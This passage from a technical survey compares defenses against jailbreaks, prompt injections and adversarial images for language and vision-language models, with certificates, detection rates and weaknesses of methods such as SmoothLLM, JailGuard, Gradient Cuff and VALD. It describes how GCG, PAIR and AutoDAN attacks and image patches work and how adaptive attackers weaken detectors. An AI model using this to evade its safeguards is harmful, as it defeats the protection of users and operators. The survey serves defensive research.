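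Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if the attack survives with probability at most ε once at least k characters have changed. The original definition is the special case ε = 0. They describe the original assumption as "overly conservative", but it is optimistic, because it credits the defense with stopping every copy that has enough changes. Under the new definition,

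α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(X ≥ k).

In their worked case, an operator wants at least a 95% chance of stopping GCG on Llama 2, and accepts ε = 0.05.

1. The fitted curve falls to 0.05 at k = 5.49, so the operator sets k = 6.
2. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix. With q = 0.10, each copy has 24 selected characters, and on average ten fall in the suffix.
3. The probability that at least six fall there is about 0.978.
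4. One altered copy therefore stops the attack with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929.

A single copy almost meets the target. Two copies give 99.5%, three give 98.6% (three votes can't tie), and ten give 99.998%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten, far more than this target requires.

The 99.998% figure depends on ε, which comes from a curve averaged over many suffixes, but the formula requires the value for the particular suffix in the prompt. Suppose that 5% of suffixes survived any number of changes and the other 95% never survived six or more. The average would still be 5%, and the formula would predict that about 1 attack in 50,000 gets past ten copies, but the robust 5% would win every vote. The 1.3% floor in the fitted curve may come partly from such suffixes, though a judge that mislabels a few responses would also produce a floor.

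Both SmoothLLM certificates also don't cover attackers who prepare for random character changes. Robey and colleagues tried one such attack, which did no better than ordinary GCG, but other such attacks might.

### Hiding tokens instead of changing characters

A defender who hides parts of the prompt can obtain a certificate for text without assuming how an attack works. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, give the model random subsets of a prompt's tokens, along with the full fixed template around it, and take a majority vote on whether to refuse or comply.

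Suppose that the prompt has n tokens, the attacker replaces r of them, and each copy shows s. The probability that a copy shows none of the attacker's tokens is

P₀ = C(n − r, s) / C(n, s).

Such a copy is identical with and without the attack, so the model treats it the same way. The attack can therefore change the majority's share of the vote by at most 1 − P₀. If the share was p before the attack, the majority is safe when

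p > 1/2 + (1 − P₀).

If a prompt has 100 tokens, each copy shows ten and the attacker replaces five, P₀ is 0.58, so the majority is safe if its original share was above 92%. If the attacker controls 20 tokens, a common length for a GCG suffix, P₀ falls to 0.10 and no certificate is possible. A certificate requires P₀ above one half, so each copy could show at most three tokens, and few requests are recognisable from three tokens.

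Cheng and colleagues print a looser condition than this one, and it doesn't guarantee that the majority survives. In the five-token example, any majority would satisfy it, so the radii it certifies are too large. Their measured attack success rates don't depend on that condition. On Llama 3, the method reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept a usefulness score of 94.1% on harmless prompts, compared with 74.3% for character-level smoothing. Much of this performance depends on extra training that teaches the model to judge requests from partly hidden prompts.

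*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) masks random words, has the same model fill the gaps, and then votes. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, notes that the method claims no certificate against jailbreaks.

### Rewriting the prompt

A paraphrase can change nearly every character of a prompt and still keep its meaning. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested the simplest version, in which one language model rewrites the prompt and the target model answers only the rewritten version. On Vicuna and Guanaco, the two models for which the attacks had been optimised, this lowered the attack success rate almost to its level without an attack. It also made answers to ordinary prompts worse. The paper therefore recommends paraphrasing only prompts that another detector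 has flagged, so that a false alarm leads to a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal.

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, combined rewriting with a vote. The model rewrites the prompt ten times, answers each version, and returns a response from the majority. There are seven kinds of rewriting:

- correcting the spelling
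- putting the verbs in the past tense
- replacing words with synonyms
- translating into French
- summarising
- paraphrasing
- reformatting with headings and lists.

Each kind of alteration suits different prompts. Correcting the spelling changes most of a gibberish suffix but leaves a fluent role-play story unchanged. A summary may drop the story and keep only the request, which the model then refuses. But it can also drop a detail that a harmless user cares about.

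Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the kind of rewriting for each prompt. They rewarded the network when the model refused a rewritten jailbreak prompt or correctly answered a rewritten harmless one. The table gives their results for Vicuna (13B). The AutoDAN attack improves handwritten jailbreak prompts by repeatedly selecting and recombining them. The last column counts calls to a language model for rewriting and answering, but not for judging.

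| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Instructions followed | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 1 |
| One paraphrase | 20% | 36% | 50% | 29.8% | 2 |
| SmoothLLM, 10% swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% | 10 |
| Ten paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7% | 20 |
| Ten summaries | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% | 20 |
| Random choice of rewriting | 8% | 44% | 44% | 30.7% | 20 |
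| Learned choice of rewriting | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% | 20 |

Voting over ten paraphrases was hardly better against attacks than a single paraphrase, and slightly worse against PAIR and AutoDAN. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-3.5 wrote the single paraphrase and Vicuna wrote the ten. Still, the result is consistent with how majority voting works, because if most paraphrases of a role-play story keep the story, most copies still jailbreak the model, and a vote makes that outcome more likely than a single paraphrase does.

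Choosing alterations with the trained network worked much better than choosing them at random, both for stopping attacks and for following instructions. The network tended to choose summaries and reformatting for jailbreak prompts, and spelling or tense changes for harmless ones. It therefore works partly as an attack detector that adjusts how strongly each prompt is altered. Its training set included GCG and PAIR prompts, so its good results on those two attacks are less surprising. It was not trained on AutoDAN prompts, but it still reduced that attack's success rate by about as much as ten summaries did. Each attack was tested with 50 harmful requests, so a difference of two percentage points is one request.

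SmoothLLM reduced usefulness far more here than Robey and colleagues' description of the trade-off as modest suggests. Vicuna followed 46.8% of the instructions without a defense and 18.7% when SmoothLLM randomly swapped one character in ten in each copy, and GPT-3.5's score fell from 60.8% to 38.3%. An instruction such as "use no capital letters" depends on a few words, which random changes can easily damage.

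Paraphrasing also shows that GCG's suffixes aren't always meaningless to the model. In one case, Vicuna answered an attacked prompt with a guide that used "mathematical equations (in a humorous way)", although the suffix looked like noise. When asked to paraphrase the same prompt, it wrote a request that mentioned mathematical concepts and humour. Ji and colleagues read 100 such paraphrases and found that 83 had turned the suffix into a recognisable instruction, such as a required output format, a programming task or a role to play. The other 17 left the suffix out. The researchers also showed people a response and two paraphrased prompts, and asked which prompt had produced it. People chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A paraphrase can therefore translate a suffix into plain language instead of removing it, and the defense then depends on the model refusing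 the plain version.

### Damaging a prompt and then repairing it

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combine character changes, which stop suffixes well but damage the text, with rewriting, which produces readable text but may preserve the attack. They randomly change characters or words in each copy, then have a language model repair it with one of Ji and colleagues' seven kinds of rewriting. The target model answers the repaired copies, and if the majority of its answers are refusals, the defense returns one of them. Otherwise the target model answers the original request, so a harmless user doesn't receive an answer to a garbled question.

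In the paper's examples, the repaired prompt differed from both the damaged copy and the original, because the damage is local and the repair rewrites the whole text. On Vicuna, GCG attacks succeeded in 7.2% of cases with damage alone and in none when repair was added.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 (7B), the newest model in the tests. Both methods that rewrite prompts are trained to choose how to rewrite them. AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that discovers and combines jailbreak strategies.

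| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.4% | 14% | 46% | 56.2% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

SmoothLLM stopped fewer than half of the successful GCG attacks on Qwen2.5, though on Vicuna it reduced their success rate from 95.2% to 8.6%. The fragility that Robey and colleagues found in GCG suffixes evidently varies by model. GCG rarely worked on Qwen2.5, and the few suffixes that did work may have been unusually robust. Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing did slightly better than semantic smoothing on each attack, but it still let through more than a third of the AutoDAN-Turbo attacks.

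The most effective way to alter the copies depends on the attack. In a separate test with ten copies and 10% of the text changed, swapping characters reduced GCG's success rate from 95% to 3% but PAIR's only from 98% to 72%. Replacing words reduced GCG's to 17% and PAIR's to 50%. Since a defender doesn't know which attack to expect, Lin and colleagues choose between the two kinds of alteration at random.

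With ten copies, the method needs ten calls for repair and ten for answers, plus another to answer the original prompt if it passes the vote. This took 7.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.7 seconds for the undefended model. Two copies took 1.6 seconds and were almost as effective against GCG on Llama 2, where at most 1.0% of attacks succeeded with any kind of damage. But with two copies, a single mistaken refusal is enough to reject a harmless request.

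The guarantee in the paper's title concerns the vote. Lin and colleagues prove that the defense succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

They call this bound tight, but it requires α to be at least 0.89 for a 95% chance with ten copies, while the exact binomial sum requires only about 0.70. They link α to the amount of damage by assuming that α rises at least in proportion to q, and they call the rate of increase a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a quantity can change, so it can't guarantee any increase. The operator still has to measure α for each kind of attack, and the guarantee doesn't cover attacks for which α is below one half.

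## Detecting attacks on language models from differing responses

SmoothLLM shows the user only a response from the majority of the altered copies, so the user can't see when the copies disagree. A detector uses that disagreement as the warning sign. If each altered copy has a 30% chance of stopping a jailbreak, a vote among eight copies stops the attack 19% of the time. At least one copy stops it 94% of the time, so a detector that reacts to a single refusal would catch far more attacks.

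The same sensitivity causes false alarms. If each copy of a harmless prompt has a 2% chance of getting an odd response, there is a 15% chance that at least one of eight copies will get one. Those odd responses would almost never change the result of a vote.

### JailGuard

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JAILGUARD*, built a detector for both jailbreaks and prompt injections. It works as follows.

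1. Make eight altered copies of the input.
2. Run the model on each copy and collect the responses.
3. Turn each response into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words, and compute the cosine similarity S_ij for every pair of responses.
4. Divide each row of the similarity table by its sum, so that it adds up to 1. Call the result for response i the distribution Q_i.
5. Compare every pair of distributions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(Q_i‖Q_j) = Σ Q_i(k) log(Q_i(k) / Q_j(k)), summed over all responses k. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as they differ.
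6. Flag the input if any divergence reaches a threshold, 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images.

Suppose a pupil uses the retired-teacher story to ask the homework helper for the answer key, and the detector makes only three copies. The helper replies "Sorry, I can't share the answer key" to the first, "I'm sorry, but I can't give you the answers" to the second, and "1: Paris. 2: Rome. 3: Madrid" to the third. The table of similarities might look like this, with invented values.

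| Response | Similarity to 1 | Similarity to 2 | Similarity to 3 | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (refusal) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.392, 0.373, 0.235 |
| 2 (refusal) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.373, 0.392, 0.235 |
| 3 (answer) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.273, 0.273, 0.455 |

The two refusals have a divergence of only 0.001. Between the answer and the first refusal it is

D(Q₃‖Q₁) = −0.099 − 0.085 + 0.299 = 0.115,

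which is well above 0.02, so JailGuard flags the prompt. (The divergence in the other direction is 0.104. JailGuard checks both.)

If all three responses had been refusals, the divergences would have been close to zero. JailGuard therefore has an extra rule that flags any input for which every response contains a refusal phrase. If all three had given the answers, JailGuard would have let the prompt through, which is correct for a harmless prompt but wrong for a jailbreak that still works after the changes.

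With eight copies, one unusual response can still trigger the alarm. If the other seven are identical, it does so when its similarity to them falls below about 0.75.

### What JailGuard detected

JailGuard alters inputs with 18 mutators, eight for text and ten for images. Most of the text mutators change characters at random, add punctuation, substitute synonyms, or translate the text into another language and back. Two targeted mutators concentrate on sentences containing the prompt's most frequent words, because role-play jailbreaks tend to repeat the names and rules of their fictional characters. These two mutators alter about 2.5% of the characters in the three sentences that score highest for frequent words and 0.5% elsewhere.

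Zhang and colleagues tested the text version on GPT-3.5 with 2,000 jailbreaks, 2,000 prompt injections and 6,000 harmless instructions. They included only attacks that had worked on the model.

| Mutator | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 65.7% | 8.1% | 81.4% |
| Synonyms | 79.3% | 27.5% | 75.2% |
| Translation there and back | 83.4% | 20.7% | 80.9% |
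| Targeted insertion | 79.2% | 11.6% | 84.7% |
| Default mixture | 86.1% | 13.8% | 86.1% |

The default mixture applies targeted insertion to about half of the copies and extra punctuation or translation to the rest. These changes suit different attacks. Extra punctuation hardly disturbs a long role-play story, whereas translation rewrites it but also changes the meaning of harmless prompts more often.

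For images, the default mixture of rotation, blur and fewer colour levels detected 88.3% of 400 attacks on MiniGPT-4, an early model that reads images and text. It also flagged 20.7% of 600 harmless inputs, so its overall accuracy was 82.9%.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds and the mixtures using 70% of the data, then reported results on the whole dataset. Attacks also made up 40% of the test inputs. If only 1 input in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of the inputs flagged by the text detector would be attacks.

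JailGuard reports an experiment that kept its altered copies but replaced the divergence with SmoothLLM's vote on refusal phrases. The detection rate fell from 86.1% to 41.8%. Part of the drop comes from the vote, which needs several refusals instead of one odd response. But half of the attacks were prompt injections, and when an injection fails, the model usually does the user's task instead of refusing, so no way of counting refusal phrases can detect the change.

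More copies catch more attacks. In a smaller test, the detection rate for text rose from 66% with two copies to 100% with 32. But accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies for most mutators, because extra copies also gave harmless prompts more chances to produce an odd response. Eight copies used roughly 3,600 to 4,000 tokens per prompt, which cost about one US cent at GPT-3.5 prices and took one to two seconds when the model processed the copies together.

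### Measuring how easily a refusal returns

A detector designed only for jailbreaks can ignore most of a response and check whether the model refuses. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, do this by estimating how sharply the chance of a refusal changes near the prompt. If the model refuses prompt x with probability p(x), they define the refusal loss as

φ(x) = 1 − p(x),

the probability that the model does not refuse. They found that this probability tends to change more steeply around jailbreak prompts than around harmless ones.

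The test has two stages. First, it runs the model ten times on the unchanged prompt and rejects the prompt if more than half of the responses are refusals. Otherwise, it adds a small random vector to the embedding of every token, meaning the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. It runs the model ten more times and measures how far the share of non-refusals has moved. It repeats this for ten random vectors u_i, and estimates the gradient as

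g = (1/10) Σ ((f(x + 0.02u_i) − f(x)) / 0.02) u_i,

where f is the measured share of non-refusals. If g is longer than a threshold, the test rejects the prompt. (The printed formula leaves out the factor 1/10, but the reported lengths fit an average.)

On Llama 2, the length can hardly exceed about 1,013, which it reaches when the model answers the original prompt every time and refuses every noisy copy. This was the median length for GCG prompts. The detection threshold was 429, which corresponds to the refusal rate changing by about 42 percentage points in each of the ten directions.

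Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, search for a disturbance that makes the model refuse, instead of averaging over random ones. They assume that an attacker starts with a request the model refuses and revises it until the model answers, so the successful prompt should be a rare exception among many similar prompts that fail. If the search finds such a disturbance within a fixed number of attempts, the detector flags the prompt.

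As Lin and colleagues increased the noise, refusals alternated with unaffected answers, and very strong noise produced gibberish. Since more noise did not steadily make refusals more likely, they looked for directions that would, by converting the altered embeddings that had caused refusals back into the nearest tokens. On Llama 2 and Vicuna, three tokens accounted for about 90% of the results. On Qwen2.5, the most common was "aquarium". The search first moves a token's embedding towards each of these anchor tokens in four steps, then tries random amounts of noise.

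The table compares the two methods. All of Gradient Cuff's figures also include refusals by the model itself. The averages cover different sets of attacks, with six attacks for Gradient Cuff and five for the noise search.

| Method and model | GCG detected | PAIR detected | Average over attacks | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff, Llama 2 (7B) | 98.8% | 77.0% | 88.3% | 2.2% |
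| Gradient Cuff, Vicuna (7B) | 89.2% | 69.4% | 74.3% | 3.4% |
| Noise search, Vicuna (13B) | 99% | 100% | 90% | 0–1% |
| Noise search, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 100% | 87% | 87% | 0% |

Much of Gradient Cuff's success comes from its second stage. Without it, the average detection rate was 69.8% on Llama 2 and 29.6% on Vicuna. The method makes up to 110 model calls for each prompt. Vicuna's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 46.2% with Gradient Cuff and 30.3% with SmoothLLM, because Gradient Cuff lets the model answer the original question instead of a damaged copy. But an attacker who revised PAIR prompts against the defended Vicuna model reduced the detection rate from 69.4% to 35.6%.

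The noise search did worst against AutoDAN-Turbo, detecting 65% of its prompts on Vicuna and 52% on Qwen2.5. GuardReasoner, a separate model trained to recognise harmful requests, detected 65% on Qwen2.5 but flagged 24% to 38% of harmless prompts. The search usually finds a refusal quickly if there is one, and its detection rate reached about 90% within 50 attempts. Harmless prompts take more computation, since the detector has to use all its attempts before letting them through.

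Both methods need access to the model's embeddings. To test models without that access, Lin and colleagues found suitable noise on an open model, converted the altered embeddings into words, and put those words into the prompt. With many replacements, this method detected 71% of PAIR prompts on GPT-4.1 and 83% on Gemini 2.5. With only one, it detected 33% and 27%. The paper gives no false-positive rates for this version, although each extra replacement is also another chance for the model to refuse a harmless prompt.

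Checking whether refusals return when the input is altered only works if the model would have refused the plain request. This test can't detect an instruction in a recipe page that tells an assistant to add a joke about pirates, because a model has no reason to refuse to tell a joke. JailGuard can detect this injection if some of the altered copies produce a summary without the joke.

### Differing responses to harmless prompts

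A change in response is useful evidence of an attack only if harmless prompts usually get stable responses. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so even an unchanged prompt can get different responses. *Ask Again* (2026) repeated the same queries on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. At most 0.062% of answer pairs had the same text, ignoring capital letters and spacing. A detector that required identical wording would therefore flag nearly every prompt.

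Some of these differences change whether the answer is correct. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), researchers gave current models 25 solvable problems three times each. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 every time. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 at least once but only 16 every time, so its success on eight problems depended on the run.

Rephrasing can also make responses vary. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models harmless factual and mathematical questions in several wordings. They turned off random word choice and checked automatically that the paraphrases kept the meaning. They then counted the questions for which different wordings produced conflicting results, such as a correct answer and a wrong one.

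| Model | Short facts (SimpleQA) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.7% | 21.0% | 15.1% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 35.5% | 25.8% | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 8.2% | 41.1% | 47.6% | 27.1% |

The smallest model looks stable on SimpleQA only because it got almost every question wrong. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were generally more stable. Some of the conflicts may come from imperfect paraphrases, since human annotators agreed that the wordings asked the same thing in only 92% to 98% of cases. Imperfect paraphrases are unlikely to explain all of a 30% conflict rate. GPT-4.1 is also not one of the newest models.

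Newer models' answers also change with wording, and how much depends on the task. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave both versions of a paraphrased moral question the same yes-or-no verdict in at least nine of ten pairs. With only ten pairs, the true rate could be considerably lower. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judge how exposed 1,000 work tasks were to automation, and reworded the instructions three times. Between 84% and 89% of the yes-or-no labels stayed the same.

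Responses to open-ended tasks vary more. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how far a model's creative output departs from familiar patterns, on a ten-point scale. Across six wordings of the same prompt, average scores ranged from 3.8 to 6.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 2.1 to 5.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Zhang and colleagues report that JailGuard raised false alarms on open-ended requests, such as suggesting names for a friendly chat group, where every run can produce a completely different list.

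Checking only for refusals avoids this problem, because a model that suggests different names each time still isn't refusing. But refusals can be unstable for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on requests for criminal legal work and reworded the introduction that said the user was a lawyer. The rewording raised refusals by one model, Apertus, from 34 to 57 out of 200, but changed a Llama model's count by only one. The low false-positive rates of Gradient Cuff and the noise search were measured on general instructions, and Hu and colleagues had removed toxic prompts from the instructions they used. Neither rate shows how often the tests would flag a lawyer or a security researcher.

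### Reducing false alarms

The simplest remedy is to set the threshold using harmless prompts like those the system will receive. Hu and colleagues set theirs so that the two stages together rejected at most 5% of such prompts. Zhang and colleagues instead chose JailGuard's threshold for its overall performance on a mix of prompts that included many attacks. That single threshold has to work for both factual questions and requests for ideas, so they suggest adding a separate filter to recognise open-ended prompts.

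A detector can also measure how much the responses to the unaltered prompt vary. Gradient Cuff runs the unaltered prompt ten times and compares the result with those from the noisy copies. JailGuard only compares responses to altered copies with one another, so it can't separate the effect of the alteration from that of random word choice.

Fixing the sampling removes much of the randomness. The usual way is to set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero. The detector can do this for its test copies without affecting the user's own response. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured the effect on refusals by giving 876 plainly harmful requests to four small models, five times at each temperature. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial answer or full answer. On average, the label changed at least once for 19% of requests at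 temperature 1 and for 8% at temperature 0. Some of the remaining changes came from the judge labelling similar responses differently.

Even without random word choice, small differences in how hardware and software carry out a calculation can change a model's output. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) ran the same maths questions twice with random word choice turned off and found that 1.2% to 2.3% of results changed between right and wrong. Turning it off also doesn't remove sensitivity to wording, which Faghih and colleagues measured under the same condition.

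Comparing meaning instead of exact words avoids many of the remaining false alarms. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) asked the two models questions about H5N1 bird flu and used a language model that turns text into vectors to compare the answers. Average agreement was above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though long answers rarely repeat word for word.

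JailGuard's averaged word vectors are a cruder measure. When Zhang and colleagues asked which pole Antarctica is at, most responses put it at the South Pole in similar words. One gave the same answer in a longer comparison with the Arctic, which raised the divergence to 0.11, more than five times the threshold.

A similarity measure that ignores differences in phrasing can also miss an attack. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an injection makes a spam filter answer "Not spam" about a lottery scam. The correct answer differs by only one word, so a measure of general similarity may treat the two as nearly the same. For a task with a few fixed answers, the detector can avoid this problem by comparing the labels directly.

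## Images and audio given to multimodal models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question as input and produces free text. An encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, which a language model processes along with the question. An attacker can adjust the pixels as finely as for an image classifier, but a defender who runs the model twice must compare two texts rather than two lists of probabilities. Both answers may be correct even if one mentions "a dog on a lawn" and the other "a black animal playing outdoors".

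A manipulated image may make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, give it instructions the user never wrote, or make it describe the picture wrongly. In *VALD*, Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026) show a manipulated photograph of a dog with a frisbee that LLaVA, an open vision-language model, describes as a red fire hydrant. A test that looks for refusals can't detect this error, and the caption sounds plausible to anyone who hasn't seen the photograph.

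### Comparing answers about altered copies

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents SmoothVLM, which applies SmoothLLM's vote to images and is designed to defend against adversarial patches. One of the paper's two attacks chooses a patch that makes the encoder's vectors resemble those of another picture, such as one of a gun. The other chooses a patch that makes a particular harmful text a likely response.

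In a first test on 300 attacked images that had all fooled the model, randomly blacking out enough pixels inside the attacker's patch cut the attack success rate to about 5%. A real defender doesn't know where the patch is, so SmoothVLM blacks out random pixels across the whole image and takes a vote over several such copies. With ten copies, fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4.

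To decide whether an attack had worked, a language model compared each response with the attacker's target text, which a defender wouldn't have in practice. In their own version of SmoothVLM, Kadvil and colleagues instead group the responses by comparing each with the one for the unaltered image, then return a response from the larger group.

The certificate resembles SmoothLLM's, with pixels instead of characters. It assumes that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once a fraction q of the patch's pixels are black, and that blacking out the rest of the picture lowers this probability by at most μ. If the patch has n pixels and the defense blacks out each pixel with probability p, one copy stops the attack with probability

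α ≥ (1 − ε − μ) × P(at least qn of the n patch pixels are black).

Since a patch has many pixels, the last factor changes abruptly around p = q. For example, if a 32×32-pixel patch fails once 10% of its pixels are black, it almost never fails when the defense blacks out 5% of the image, fails about half the time at 10%, and almost always fails at 15%. At 15%, if ε and μ are both 0.05, α is at least about 0.90, and ten copies stop the attack 99.99% of the time. But q, ε and μ depend on the attack, so the operator has to measure them, as with SmoothLLM.

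Sun and colleagues also optimised patches to survive random masking. After 8,000 steps, the attack still hadn't come close enough to its target to work. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of controlling a long series of words instead of one label. The failed attempt is some evidence that such patches are hard to make, though an attacker with a better optimiser or more time might succeed. They say SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to attacks that change the whole image slightly, because they could not find a good defence against adaptive versions of those attacks.

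A vote returns one response and discards the information in the others. Partial-perception supervision, which Qi Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the answers about parts of the image to guide the final answer. For the attacked photograph, answers about different crops might mention a dog, grass and a frisbee. The model would then receive these answers with the full image and could revise its answer about a hydrant. Kadvil and colleagues note that this requires a capable vision-language model, such as GPT-4o mini, because the same model must process the attacked image and resolve the conflict between the answers.

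### Comparing the image with the text

A jailbreak that uses an image also includes a written request, and a defender can measure how closely the two are related. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* that an optimised jailbreak image was almost always closer to a given harmful request than a clean image was, as measured by LLaVA's encoders. They attribute this to the optimisation putting some of the harmful content into the picture. But similarity varies greatly from one request to another, so no single cutoff separates clean images from attacked ones.

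Their detector, CIDER, therefore measures how the similarity changes when a denoising model cleans the image:

s = cos(request, image) − cos(request, denoised image).

The detector runs the denoiser for 350 steps, checks the similarity every 50 steps, and refuses the request if s exceeds a threshold at any check. The threshold lets through 95% of clean images paired with harmful requests. Denoising alone often failed to stop the jailbreak, but it moved the image's vector far enough to be detected.

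CIDER detected 79.7% of 800 pairs of requests and attacked images. JailGuard, which compares responses to altered copies of an input, detected between 32% and 94%, depending on the model. It did best with GPT-4V, whose safety training made it more likely to refuse altered copies. CIDER uses the same encoders whichever model it protects. It added about one second per input, while JailGuard took eight to nine times as long as the unprotected model. With CIDER, the attack success rate on LLaVA fell from 60% to 0%. However, the 800 pairs came from 160 requests and a small set of attacked images, so they provide little evidence of how detection varies between images. CIDER's detection rate was 93.9% against images from a second optimised attack.

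CIDER also lowered the models' scores on ordinary visual tasks by about 30%. Xu, Qi and colleagues blame the rule of refusing every flagged input. The clean examples used to set the threshold probably also contributed, because they paired harmful requests with unrelated photographs, whereas an ordinary question is usually about something in the picture. If denoising blurs that object, the similarity falls even though nobody has attacked the image. Answering from the denoised image instead of refusing preserved almost all of the models' usefulness but greatly weakened the defense.

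A defender can also check whether the model's answer fits the picture. Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, do this in three steps:

1. Ask the vision-language model for a caption.
2. Give the caption to an image generator.
3. Compare the vectors of the generated picture and the original, and raise an alarm if their similarity is too low.

For the attacked photograph of a dog, the generator would draw a fire hydrant. Even when the caption is correct, the generated dog may have a different breed or background, so the method compares vectors that represent content instead of comparing pixels. To make evasion harder, one version chooses the generator and the encoders at random for each input and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights.

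The table gives the detection accuracy of this version and four other methods on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Fares and colleagues adapted JailGuard and SmoothVLM to the task.

| Model and attack | CIDER | JailGuard | SmoothVLM | Partial-perception supervision | MirrorCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, AttackVLM with queries | 77% | 80% | 78% | 83% | 99% |
| UniDiffuser, AttackVLM by transfer | 84% | 81% | 82% | 83% | 95% |
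| LLaVA, Attack-MMFM | 83% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| MiniGPT-4, AttackVLM by transfer | 85% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 67% |

MirrorCheck works only if attacked images produce much worse captions than clean ones. With one of its settings, the average similarity for BLIP-2 was 0.73 for clean images and 0.38 for attacked ones. For MiniGPT-4, the averages were 0.65 and 0.57, so the scores for clean and attacked images probably overlapped heavily. The method chooses its threshold using both clean and attacked images, which a defender facing an unknown attack can't do. It took about 15 seconds per image, though a faster generator setting cut this to 1.2 seconds and slightly reduced accuracy.

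Fares and colleagues also attacked the whole procedure, optimising images to fool the model while keeping the generated picture similar to the original. Detection accuracy stayed above 98% with at least seven encoders. However, they used only ten pairs of images and targets, too few to support their claim that such attacks are computationally intractable.

### VALD: a cheap check before an expensive one

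Running a model on ten copies of every image wastes most of the computation if attacks are rare. VALD, which has four stages, begins with a check that needs only the image encoder and continues only if that check finds something unusual.

1. Make ten altered copies using large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression. Compute the average distance between the original image's vector and those of the copies. If this is below a threshold, return the model's ordinary answer.
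2. Otherwise, ask the model to describe the original and all ten copies.
3. Compare the descriptions using JailGuard's divergence test. If they agree closely enough, return the description of the original.
4. If they don't, give all the descriptions to a larger language model, which combines them into one.

The first threshold is the 95th percentile of the distances for clean images, so about 5% of clean images go on to the second stage. The defender can set this threshold without any attacked images. The encoder processes the copies in one batch, which takes much less compute than generating ten descriptions.

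In one of Kadvil and colleagues' examples, the model describes an attacked picture of a wooden bench in a snowy park as a coconut beauty product. Most descriptions of the altered copies mention the bench, the snow and the trees, but one adds a bird and another adds a green object in the tree. In the last stage, the language model keeps the details that most of the descriptions share and drops the coconut product, the bird and the green object. It isn't given the image, so the attack can influence it only through the descriptions. A simple vote among the descriptions might have returned the one with the bird.

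Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD on 1,000 photographs and scored each description by how closely its meaning matched human captions. The table gives the average scores for LLaVA, with pixel changes limited to 16/255. The first two attacks use the image encoder's parameters, while M-Attack needs no access to the target model.

| Images | No defense | SmoothVLM | VALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.722 | 0.713 | 0.723 |
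| MF-ii | 0.268 | 0.679 | 0.716 |
| MixAttack | 0.440 | 0.653 | 0.701 |
| M-Attack | 0.360 | 0.667 | 0.673 |

SmoothVLM recovered most of the quality lost to these attacks, even though they change the whole image. Its weakness to whole-image attacks therefore applies to attackers who prepare for the defense. Much of VALD's advantage on the first two attacks comes from its choice of transformations. SmoothVLM's scores rose to 0.703 and 0.685 when it used the same transformations.

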